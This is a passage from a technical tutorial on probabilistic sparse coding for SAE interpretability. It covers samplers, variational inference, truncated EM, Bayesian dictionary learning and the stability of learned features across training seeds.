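$$v = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad m_i = \frac{v\,(d_i \cdot r_i)}{\sigma^2}$$

If the switch is 1, the strength is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $m_i$ and variance $v$. The first term in the switch's log-odds is the prior log-odds, the second penalizes the feature for having a strength that could have taken many other values, and the third is the evidence from $x$. In the two-feature example, the first two terms add up to −3.72 and the third is $10.5\,m_i^2$. When feature 2 is off, $m_1$ is 0.90 and the log-odds are 4.85, so feature 1 is switched on with probability 99.2%.

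Drawing the switch and the strength separately works badly because, while a feature is off, its strength is a random draw from the slab, and the feature can turn on only if that draw happens to fit $x$. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla observed that the paired sampler, which draws both together, moves between active sets much faster.

With enough sweeps, Gibbs sampling can be very accurate. *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (Li, Golub and Lu, 2026) tested it on simulated regression problems, which have the same mathematical form, with predictors corresponding to features, coefficients to strengths, and correlation between predictors to overlap. With ten predictors, three of them correlated at 0.9, its estimated activation probabilities were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. The paper's own method, which fits a mixture of simpler distributions, was off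 by 3.7 points.

But the sampler may need a very large number of sweeps. A sampler that changes one switch at a time must pass through "both" or "neither" to get from "feature 1 only" to "feature 2 only". In the two-feature example, a sampler that averages over the strengths makes this crossing about once every nine sweeps. If the features are near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.99, $x$ is twice as long, and the prior activity is lowered to 1%, a crossing takes about 50 sweeps. In the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features, if 64 are active per token, the average activity is 4 in a million. At that activity, the same crossing takes about 125,000 sweeps. A run of a few thousand sweeps would probably show one feature on almost all the time and the other, equally plausible feature almost never.

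One remedy is to let the sampler swap an active feature for an inactive one in a single step, as Li and colleagues do. They ran four chains of 3,000 sweeps on each dataset and checked whether the chains agreed. At a correlation of 0.9, the chains agreed on all 50 datasets with ten predictors, but on only 24 of the 50 with a hundred predictors.

### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling changes all the strengths at once. It takes gradient descent on the negative log posterior $E(z)$, which would normally find a MAP estimate, and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ at every step:

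$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla E(z) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

With a small step size $\eta$ and a long run, the time spent near each code becomes proportional to its posterior probability, so the run gives you samples from the posterior. Each step takes little more computation than an optimiser's step, but you need many steps.

A spike has no gradient to follow. Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics*, solved this with an auxiliary number $u_i$ for each feature. The walk moves $u_i$, and the strength is

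$$z_i = \max(0,\; |u_i| - u_0)$$

Under the prior, $|u_i|$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, so the feature's prior activity, the probability that $|u_i|$ exceeds the threshold $u_0$, is $e^{-\lambda u_0}$. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, a threshold of 2.3 gives an activity of 10%. The activation probability is the fraction of time that $|u_i|$ is above the threshold.

Fang and colleagues point out that a MAP estimate would be useless with this prior. The spike puts nonzero probability on a single point, where the density is infinite, so the posterior peaks at the all-zero code whatever $x$ is.

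Fang and colleagues tested the sampler on artificial images made of horizontal and vertical bars, and compared it with two methods that compute MAP estimates under an L1 penalty. All three learned the correct bars, but only the Langevin samples, pooled over many images, had the same distribution of strengths as the prior that generated the data. The match disappeared when a random dictionary replaced the correct one, so the samples evidently depended on the images. Because the test concerns averages over a dataset, it can't show that the activation probabilities for any one image were right, and they did not compare those probabilities with exact ones.

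When they gave the model twice as many features as there were bars and let it learn the activity too, it learned two copies of each bar, each with half the true activity. An activation probability of 50% could then mean that the bar is certainly present but either copy is equally likely to be the active one.

The threshold also makes it harder for the sampler to activate an inactive feature. In Fang and colleagues' update, $x$ affects $u_i$ only while $|u_i|$ is above $u_0$. Below it, $u_i$ moves under the prior and the noise alone, so an inactive feature must drift up to the threshold by chance before the evidence for it has any effect. That is tolerable at an activity of 10%, but at 4 in a million the threshold is 12.4, and the prior keeps pulling $u_i$ back to zero. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that simple Langevin dynamics can be slow to explore a posterior. They hope that analog circuits,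 which produce noise anyway, will eventually make it efficient, but they ran their experiments as digital simulations.

### Variational inference and the ELBO

Variational inference gives up on sampling the posterior and fits a simpler distribution $q(z)$ to it. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

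The expectation $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over codes drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero if $q$ equals the posterior and positive otherwise. You can't evaluate it directly, because it contains the posterior you are looking for. But Bayes' rule says that $p(z \mid x) = p(x, z)/p(x)$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(z) - \log p(x, z)\big] + \log p(x)$$

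Now move the terms around:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x, z) - \log q(z)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the prior, the noise model and $q$, all of which you know. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of what statisticians call the evidence.

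The remaining choice is the family of distributions that $q$ may come from. The mean-field approximation makes the features independent of one another given $x$, so that $q$ is a product of one factor per feature. Each factor needs a probability $q_i$ that the feature is on, and a mean $m_i$ and variance $v$ for its strength when it is. The best value of one factor, with the others fixed, comes from the Gibbs formula with a single change. The residual subtracts the other features' average contributions instead of random draws:

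$$r_i = x - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j m_j d_j$$

Updating the factors one at a time never lowers the ELBO, and the method usually converges in far fewer sweeps than a sampler needs.

### Keeping each switch with its strength

Earlier mean-field methods also treated a feature's switch as independent of its strength. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla argued that the two belong in the same factor, because only their product affects the data. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012) independently developed a similar method in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*. They note that with separate factors, a feature's strength can never update again once the probability that the feature is on reaches zero.

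Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla compared paired and separate factors on the Boston housing data, a regression problem with 456 examples and 13 inputs. They used a very long Gibbs run as the ground truth and started each method from 300 random settings. The total error in the 13 average coefficients was 0.208 with paired factors and 0.917 with separate factors. When every switch started at exactly 0 or 1, the error was 0.204 with paired factors but rose to 1.880 with separate factors.

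Pairing is a clear improvement, but the result still depends on the starting point. Across 95% of the paired runs, errors ranged from 0.002, which is almost exactly right, to 0.454. The comparison also covers only average coefficients, not activation probabilities.

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to run paired inference on graphics processors, which are fast only when they update many features at once. Their algorithm, spike-and-slab sparse coding (S3C), therefore updates all the features simultaneously. A naive simultaneous update fails even on the two-feature example. Both features start near zero, so $x$ is unexplained and both are set to 99%. On the next round, each feature is updated as if the other already accounts for most of $x$, so both drop to 4%. They then return to 99% and keep alternating indefinitely.

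S3C prevents this with damping, which moves each value only part of the way to its new value in each round. If an update would flip the sign of a strength, S3C also caps the new size at half the old one, because the strengths of features that push against each other could otherwise flip back and forth and grow without bound. A typical run takes about 20 rounds. These shortcuts remove the guarantee that the ELBO never falls, though Goodfellow and colleagues showed it rising in practice on a batch of 5,000 image patches.

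Goodfellow and colleagues then used the activation probabilities as input to an image classifier. S3C only matched ordinary sparse coding on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, but it did better where labels were scarcer. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many labelled images for each, S3C reached 51.3% accuracy in validation. The best sparse coding result was 48.7%, and a simpler thresholding method got 49.1%, even though they tuned the other two methods and tried only one setting for S3C. With a richer way of pooling features over the image, S3C scored 53.7% on the test set, close to the best published result of 54.8%. It also scored 48.6% to win a 2011 competition that supplied only 120 labelled examples of the ten classes to recognise.

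The largest dictionary they trained had over 8,000 features, for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. S3C codes are very sparse. In one trained model with 6,000 features, 99.7% of the activation probabilities were below 1%.

None of this shows whether a feature is active in 90% of the cases where S3C assigns it a 90% probability of being active. A classifier needs similar images to have similar codes, and it can learn to correct for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

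### How independence produces false confidence

In the two-feature example, $x$ lies halfway between two features whose cosine similarity is 0.8, and each feature has an exact activation probability of 52.6%. The best independent approximation gives probabilities far from 52.6%.

To see the effect of independence by itself, leave the strengths out and approximate only the four active-set probabilities: 0.4% for neither feature, 47.0% for each alone and 5.6% for both. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the approximate activation probabilities. Maximising the ELBO over $q_1$ while holding $q_2$ fixed gives

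$$\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} = (1 - q_2)\log\frac{p(\text{1 only})}{p(\text{neither})} + q_2 \log\frac{p(\text{both})}{p(\text{2 only})}$$

The first logarithm is 4.85 and the second is −2.13, so the right side is $4.85 - 6.98\,q_2$. The update for $q_2$ is the same with the labels exchanged. We start with $q_2$ at its prior value of 10%.

| Update | Log-odds | New value |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 4.85 − 6.98 × 0.100 = 4.15 | 98.5% |
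| $q_2$ | 4.85 − 6.98 × 0.985 = −2.02 | 11.7% |
| $q_1$ | 4.85 − 6.98 × 0.117 = 4.03 | 98.3% |
| $q_2$ | 4.85 − 6.98 × 0.983 = −2.01 | 11.9% |

The numbers settle at 98.2% and 11.9%. Nothing in $x$ favours feature 1. It gets 98% because its update came first.

Better optimisation wouldn't help, because this is already the best independent approximation under the objective being optimised. The next table compares it with the alternative of giving each feature its correct probability of 52.6%. The last column, discussed further below, averages two runs.

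| | Exact | Independent, correct 52.6% each | Independent, lowest KL | Average of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Feature 1 only | 47.0% | 24.9% | 86.6% | 43.4% |
| Feature 2 only | 47.0% | 24.9% | 0.2% | 43.4% |
| Both | 5.6% | 27.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| KL from exact | 0 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The cause is the direction of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ averages over codes drawn from $q$, so it heavily penalises probability that $q$ puts where the posterior has almost none. If $q$ made the two features independently active with probability 52.6% each, both would be off 22% of the time, 61 times as often as under the posterior, which would raise the divergence. Leaving out a plausible explanation raises it much less. An approximation that puts nearly all its probability on "feature 1 only" hardly ever draws "feature 2 only", so getting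 that set's probability wrong adds almost nothing directly to the divergence.

Minimizing the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, would give the correct probability of 52.6% for each feature, but it requires averaging over the exact posterior, which nobody can compute.

The paired methods make this worse because they assume the strengths are independent too. On the same vector, the one-at-a-time paired updates converge to 99.1% and 4.0%. In the exact posterior, feature 1 can be weaker when feature 2 is on, but in the paired approximation its strength stays near 0.9 either way, which leaves little of the vector for feature 2 to explain.

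With enough damping, S3C would keep each feature's probability of being active at about 59% here, since it updates both features together and the problem is symmetric. But this balance is unstable, and any slight asymmetry in $x$ grows from round to round until one feature dominates.

### What restarts reveal

Updating feature 2 first swaps the two probabilities, to 11.9% and 98.2%, and gives exactly the same ELBO. If two runs have the same ELBO but disagree about which feature is active, that's a good sign that the vector is ambiguous. Restarts are an easy way to check for this, provided they vary the order of the updates as well as the starting values.

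Practitioners commonly restart variational methods to find the highest ELBO. Li and colleagues, for instance, run their mean-field baseline ten times, from different starts and in different orders, and keep the best run. This discards any disagreement between the runs and returns a single answer with little uncertainty.

Restarts can also all give the same wrong answer. Rotating $x$ by 7 degrees towards feature 1 changes the exact activation probabilities to 81% and 24%. The independent approximation to the four active sets now has only one solution, so every restart gives 99% and 6%. The paired version still has two solutions at this angle, but the one with the higher ELBO gives 99.5% and 3%. So although disagreement between restarts is evidence of ambiguity, agreement is only weak evidence against it.

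### Mixtures of simple approximations

You can average the two mirror-image runs instead of choosing between them. In the average, shown in the last column of the table, each feature gets 55%, the two are correctly represented as alternatives, and the divergence falls from 0.63 to 0.04. The features are independent within each run but not in the average, because learning that feature 1 is off makes it likely that the code came from the second run.

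Li and colleagues build such mixtures automatically. With components $q_1, \dots, q_C$ and weights $w_c$, the ELBO is

$$\text{ELBO}(\text{mixture}) = \sum_{c} w_c\,\text{ELBO}(q_c) + J, \qquad 0 \le J \le \log C$$

$J$ measures how much information a code gives about which component produced it, and is largest when the components cover entirely different codes. With $C$ components, the divergence can therefore be at most $\log C$ lower than with the best single one. For two components the limit is 0.69, and simple averaging already achieved a reduction of 0.59.

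Their algorithm starts from the best mean-field run. It tries splitting the largest component in two or, if that fails, adding a new one aimed at what the largest component leaves unexplained. After each attempt, it readjusts all the components and weights together and keeps the result only if the ELBO clearly improves on fresh random draws. Readjusting allows a component that had to cover two explanations to cover just one. In the two-feature example, two readjusted components can match the four probabilities exactly.

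The most informative tests used ten predictors, so Li and colleagues could score all 1,024 active sets and compute the exact posterior. The predictors included two groups of three correlated ones. Each row of the table gives the average error in the activation probabilities, in percentage points, over 50 datasets. The last column gives the error for a simpler variant that never readjusts old components.

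| Correlation within groups | Best of ten mean-field runs | Mixture, everything readjusted | Mixture, old components fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 13.2 |

Both kinds of mixture have lower error than mean-field in every row. The fully readjusted mixture removes about 60% of the error at a correlation of 0.7 but only about 20% at 0.99, where assuming independence causes the most error. The simpler variant removes about 40% at 0.99, so the full algorithm apparently doesn't find the best mixture it could.

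On larger problems, with a hundred predictors including one correlated group, the mixtures had a better ELBO than mean-field on every dataset, but their activation probabilities were not measurably better. All 100 runs reached their two-minute time limit, and giving some of them ten minutes changed little.

Better probabilities also didn't produce better lists of active predictors. In the ten-predictor problems with one correlated group, Li and colleagues counted a predictor as active if its probability exceeded 50%. At a correlation of 0.7, the share of false discoveries was 3.3% with mean-field and 5.0% with mixtures. At 0.9, it was 3.9% with mean-field and 4.9% with mixtures. Both methods found the same share of the true predictors.

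The $\log C$ limit suggests that mixtures will approximate the posterior poorly when an activation vector is ambiguous in several places at once. If a vector contains ten separate pairs like the one in the example, the divergences add up to 6.3, so matching the posterior would take at least 500 components.

### Truncated EM

Sheikh and colleagues make no assumption of independence. Their method, truncated EM, computes exact scores for a small collection $\mathcal{K}$ of active sets and treats all the others as impossible:

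$$q(A) = \frac{p(A, x)}{\sum_{A' \in \mathcal{K}} p(A', x)} \quad \text{for } A \in \mathcal{K}, \qquad q(A) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

To choose the collection, the method first scores every feature by how well it would explain $x$ alone. It keeps the highest-scoring features and forms every combination of them up to a maximum size. It also includes every single-feature set. For a dictionary of 400 features, keeping ten and combining up to five gives 1,028 active sets instead of $2^{400}$. In the two-feature example, the collection contains all four sets, so the answer is exact.

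The divergence from the exact posterior is $-\log Q$, where $Q$ is the share of the posterior probability that the collection captures. Sheikh and colleagues measured $Q$ on artificial images of bars with 10 or 12 features, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and found averages above 0.99. A $Q$ of 0.99 corresponds to a divergence of 0.01. This was an easy case because only about two bars were active per image and any two bars shared at most one pixel, so their cosine similarity was 0.2 or less.

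They also compared truncated EM with Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla's paired method at removing noise from a photograph of a house. Both methods learned their dictionaries from the noisy image. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better.

| Noise level | Paired mean-field | Truncated EM, 256 features |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 34.29 | 33.78 |
| 25 | 31.88 | 32.01 |
| 50 | 28.08 | 28.35 |

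The differences are small, and the paired method also did better when computing time was short. As the dictionary grew, the paired method stopped improving at 64 features, while truncated EM reached 28.48 with 400 features at the highest noise level. Sheikh and colleagues suspect that the paired method stopped improving because of its independence assumption, which becomes less accurate as more features have to overlap. The two models also differ in other ways, such as whether all features share one prior activity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption.

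The weakness of truncated EM is that its preselection scores each feature separately. Suppose $x$ contains one feature at strength 10 and another, perpendicular to it, at strength 3. Suppose the dictionary also holds ten neighbours of the strong feature, each with a cosine of 0.8 to it and perpendicular to the weak one. Each neighbour scores 8, while the weak feature scores 3, so the strong feature and nine of its neighbours fill the ten places. The collection then has no combination containing both true features, and the weak feature gets a probability near zero when the exact answer is near 100%. You can't detect this by computing $Q$ in a large dictionary, because that takes the full sum, but you can enlarge the preselection and see whether the probabilities change.

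The limit on how many features a combination can contain is harder to relax. Five active features may be enough for a small image patch, but SAEs often use 64 per token, and there are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose 64 features from 100 preselected ones.

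## Learning the dictionary and measuring doubt about it

The previous section treated the dictionary as known. In practice, researchers learn it from the same activation vectors they want to explain, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries. An activation probability refers to one column of one dictionary, so it leaves out any doubt about whether another run would have learned that column.

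### Learning codes and features in turn

Dictionary learning usually alternates, as Olshausen and Field's algorithm did, between inferring codes and adjusting the columns. For the probabilistic model, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) derived the adjustment that makes the data more likely, which Fang and colleagues write as

$$\Delta D \;\propto\; \Big\langle\, \mathbb{E}_{z \mid x}\big[(x - Dz)\,z^\top\big] \Big\rangle_x$$

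The outer brackets average over inputs, and the inner expectation averages over the posterior for each input. When its feature is active, each column moves towards the unexplained part of the input, in proportion to the feature's strength.

Most methods replace the inner average with a single MAP code, which introduces errors. For example, if a feature has a true strength of 2 and the L1 penalty is $\lambda = 0.1$, the MAP strength is 1.95. This leaves a residual of $0.05\,d$, so the update lengthens the column. A longer column needs smaller strengths, which lowers the penalty, so the column keeps growing. Fang and colleagues explain that MAP-based methods therefore rescale every column to length one after each update, while methods that sample from the posterior don't need to.

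Rescaling doesn't help when the active set is wrong. Suppose $x = d_1 + d_2$, where the two features are perpendicular, and the inference step activates only feature 1. The residual is then $d_2$, and the update tilts column 1 towards feature 2. The tilted column scores higher on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, so the next round of inference is more likely to activate it there by mistake.

SAEs have the same feedback, though they train the encoder and dictionary together instead of alternating.

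### Averaging over codes with a Gaussian

Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, treated the dictionary as part of a probabilistic model with a Laplace prior. The likelihood of $x$ under a dictionary is an integral over all codes, which has no simple formula. They approximated it by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable code, $\hat z$:

$$\log p(x \mid D) \approx \log p(x, \hat z \mid D) + \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H$$

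$H$ is the curvature of the negative log posterior at $\hat z$. Sharp curvature means few other codes explain $x$ nearly as well, so the integral is small. MAP learning keeps only the first term.

The curvature term can stop the columns from growing. For a single feature with column length $\ell$, little noise and a Laplace prior of scale $b$, the first term contributes $-|x|/(b\ell)$, which increases with $\ell$, and the curvature term contributes $-\log \ell$, which decreases. Over many inputs, their sum is highest when $\ell$ equals the average of $|x|$ divided by $b$. At that length, the strengths have an average size of $b$, which matches the prior.

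The approximation has limits. A Laplace density has a corner at zero, where its curvature is undefined, so users have to smooth it. With a spike-and-slab prior, one Gaussian can't represent two competing active sets. The method still returns a single dictionary.

### A distribution over dictionaries

Bayesian dictionary learning gives the dictionary a prior too. The best-known version is the beta-process model of Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*. It is a spike-and-slab model in which the columns, each feature's activity and the noise variance are all unknown. In the finite form that *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification* (2015) gives for the beta process, the activities have the prior

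$$\pi_i \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{a}{N},\; \frac{b(N-1)}{N}\right)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the expected number of active features per input is exactly 1, however large $N$ is. Most activities are therefore close to zero. You can start with more columns than you need, and the number still in use after fitting is the inferred dictionary size.

A Gibbs sampler for this model adds three steps to the sampler for codes. After drawing every input's switches and strengths, it does the following:

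1. Redraw each column from a Gaussian. If column $i$ has a prior variance of $1/M$ in each of its $M$ coordinates, its new variance is $v = (M + \sum_t z_{ti}^2/\sigma^2)^{-1}$ per coordinate, and its mean is $\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\sum_t z_{ti}\, r_{ti}$. Here $t$ runs over the inputs and $r_{ti}$ is what the other features leave unexplained.
2. Redraw each activity from a beta distribution, after adding the number of inputs on which the feature was on to the first parameter and the number on which it was off to the second.
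3. Redraw the noise variance from a distribution centred near the average squared residual.

Zhou and colleagues used the model to remove noise from images and fill in missing pixels, without specifying the noise variance or the sparsity in advance. SAE users, by contrast, choose the dictionary size and usually $k$ or $\lambda$. Zhou, Chen and colleagues later reported significant improvements from learned dictionaries in recovering images from compressed measurements (*Nonparametric bayesian dictionary learning for analysis of noisy and incomplete images*). The finite form of the prior seems to matter little. *Independent finite approximations for Bayesian nonparametric inference* (2020) compared two such forms and found that their denoised images resembled each other more than either resembled the original.

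The model's assumption that patches are interchangeable matters more. According to *A survey of non-exchangeable priors for Bayesian nonparametric models* (2012), versions without this assumption denoised images better and used more compact dictionaries.

A full Bayesian treatment appears to help most when data are scarce. *Sparse Bayesian Dictionary Learning with a Gaussian Hierarchical Model* (2015) put priors on the dictionary and noise and recovered dictionaries considerably more accurately than existing methods, especially from few training signals. But on image denoising, all the methods it compared performed very similarly.

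The formula for $v$ shows why. Suppose the noise in a whole activation vector is as large as the feature's strength. After $n$ inputs on which the feature is active, the typical error in its column is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the column's length, or 10% after 100 inputs. A feature that is active on 4 tokens in a million is active 32,000 times in 8 billion tokens, which reduces the error to about 0.6%. If the codes were right, training an SAE on billions of tokens would leave almost no doubt about its columns. But the codes may be wrong, and a completely different dictionary may fit about as well.

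Sampling is also slow. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Image Super-resolution*, Polatkan, Zhou and colleagues (2012) first used Gibbs sampling to sharpen low-resolution images, but found it infeasible for large datasets and replaced it with a variational method.

### Equivalent dictionaries

Swapping two columns of a dictionary along with their strengths leaves every reconstruction the same. If the prior treats all features alike, the posterior has an equally high peak for every ordering of the columns. If strengths can be negative, you can also flip the sign of any column along with its strengths. A dictionary of 20 features then has about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ equivalent versions.

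This makes "the probability that feature 7 has this direction" meaningless, because 7 is an arbitrary label. Averaging over all the equivalent peaks gives the same vector for every column, and that vector is zero if signs can also flip. You can compare dictionaries using quantities that don't depend on labels, such as reconstruction error, the number of features in use, the subspace that a group of columns spans, and whether some column lies close to a given direction.

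A Gibbs sampler usually stays near one peak of the posterior, because gradually swapping two columns would take it through dictionaries that fit the data badly. This is harmless if the other peaks are only relabellings of the same features. But if another peak has different features, the sampler will usually miss it and understate the uncertainty about the dictionary.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, in an ideal case, a dictionary of "atomic" features is unique up to relabelling among dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. They assume that the dictionary reconstructs every activation vector exactly with at most $K$ features active at once, that different sparse codes give clearly different vectors, and that the data cover every combination of $K$ features in enough variety. Under the same assumptions, a smaller dictionary that still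 reconstructs every vector must use at least twice as many features for at least one input.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if the objective has a unique best dictionary and training gets close to it. More data alone doesn't guarantee either condition. SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly, and training may not find the best dictionary even if it is unique.

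### How much features vary between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

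By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the missing features were easy to interpret. One run learned a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and the feature's description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

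Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a column with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the standard is looser, since it ignores the encoder. The model and layer also differ.

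They compared several types of SAE. Here "stable" means reappearing in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" means reappearing in at most 5%.

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
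| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable features and the worst reconstruction. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper drop in stability on a smaller Pythia model, from 64% of features stable at $k = 64$ to 3% at $k = 256$, where most features had almost stopped activating.

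Longer training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Reconstruction becomes good long before features become stable. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features had a strict match, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

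Unstable features aren't simply noise, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable columns in one run span nearly the same subspace as those in another. They reproduced this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Different runs recovered roughly the same plane but different directions within it. This shows that confining many features to a plane can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

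Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed but automated descriptions of the features could still score well, so measuring stability detects a problem that readable descriptions can miss.

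### Changing the data and the dictionary size

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. But Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will still recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones.

Researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. About 70% of the columns in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Across SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the columns matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components analysis.

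Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. In the smallest dictionary, a feature that detected the initial letter "a" was active for 96% of the texts beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the best match was active for only 24% of them, because a separate feature had combined "a" with "ab". With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature was active for 95%. The drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, so it probably came from too strict a limit on $k$.

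These results are encouraging, but they don't overturn Paulo and Belrose's. The 70% figure comes from a small dictionary, and common features were the most likely to persist. A dictionary with 4,096 features can match at most about 3% of the features in one with 131,072, so the result provides little evidence about the many rare features. It also comes from embeddings of whole texts, not from activations at individual tokens.

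Peng and colleagues' explanation also gives a reason not to treat stability as a goal in itself. TopK SAEs agree more across seeds when $k$ is small, but a small $k$ can force them to merge features that tend to occur together, so every run might learn the same mixture.

### Combining several dictionaries

Since each run finds only some of the features, you can train several SAEs and combine them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways to do this. Naive bagging trains SAEs from different seeds and averages their reconstructions, which is the same as joining their dictionaries and dividing the feature strengths by the number of SAEs. Boosting trains each new SAE on the error the earlier ones leave.

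On Gemma 2 2B, ensembles of eight SAEs had stability scores of 0.63 with bagging and 0.58 with boosting, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE of the same total size. This score is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match anywhere in four other training runs. A feature needs a close match in only one of those runs to score highly, so a score of 0.63 doesn't mean that a feature reappears 63% of the time.

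Bagging can include the same feature up to eight times. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by deleting 20 features, boosting did slightly better than the single large SAE, but bagging did worse, probably because copies of the deleted features remained. Because of this duplication, the eight copies also can't be treated as independent evidence of whether a feature is active.

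Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It had more stable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Better inference with the wrong dictionary

The methods for computing a posterior assume that the dictionary's columns are right. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested how much improving inference helps when the columns are wrong. They made artificial activation vectors from known features and kept some combinations of features out of the training data. They compared the SAE's encoder with FISTA, a fast iterative method for solving the L1 problem separately for each input.

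With the true dictionary, a classifier using FISTA's codes was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations, both for 50 features and for 10,000. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA recovered the true strengths hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder did, and starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no meaningful difference. Many of the columns in the SAE's dictionary pointed in substantially wrong directions, and no choice of strengths could correct that.

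Classical dictionary learning, which alternated FISTA with updates to the columns, did better on small problems. With 100 features and 1,000 training examples, the correlation between recovered and true strengths reached about 0.98. But with 5,000 features, the learned columns had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified texts using codes for real activations from Gemma 2 2B, whose true features are unknown. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, a TopK SAE 94.6% and the raw activations 95.6%. The alternating method is therefore practical with 16,384 features, though in this test it improved on the raw activations by only 0.2 percentage points.

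FISTA returns a MAP estimate, so this experiment didn't test activation probabilities. But a posterior computed from the wrong dictionary columns gives probabilities for the wrong features, however accurate the calculation. For SAEs, researchers may need to improve the dictionary before they improve the posterior.

### Attaching a stability figure to a feature

Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance rate is the most direct way to express doubt about one feature. With two checks from Lim and colleagues, the procedure is:

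1. Train the SAE you want to use, and then $R$ more with different seeds and the same settings. Change the order of the data too if you can. Both groups kept it fixed, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes features easier to match.
2. Scale all columns to length one. For each feature in your SAE, find the most similar column in each of the others, and count a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7.
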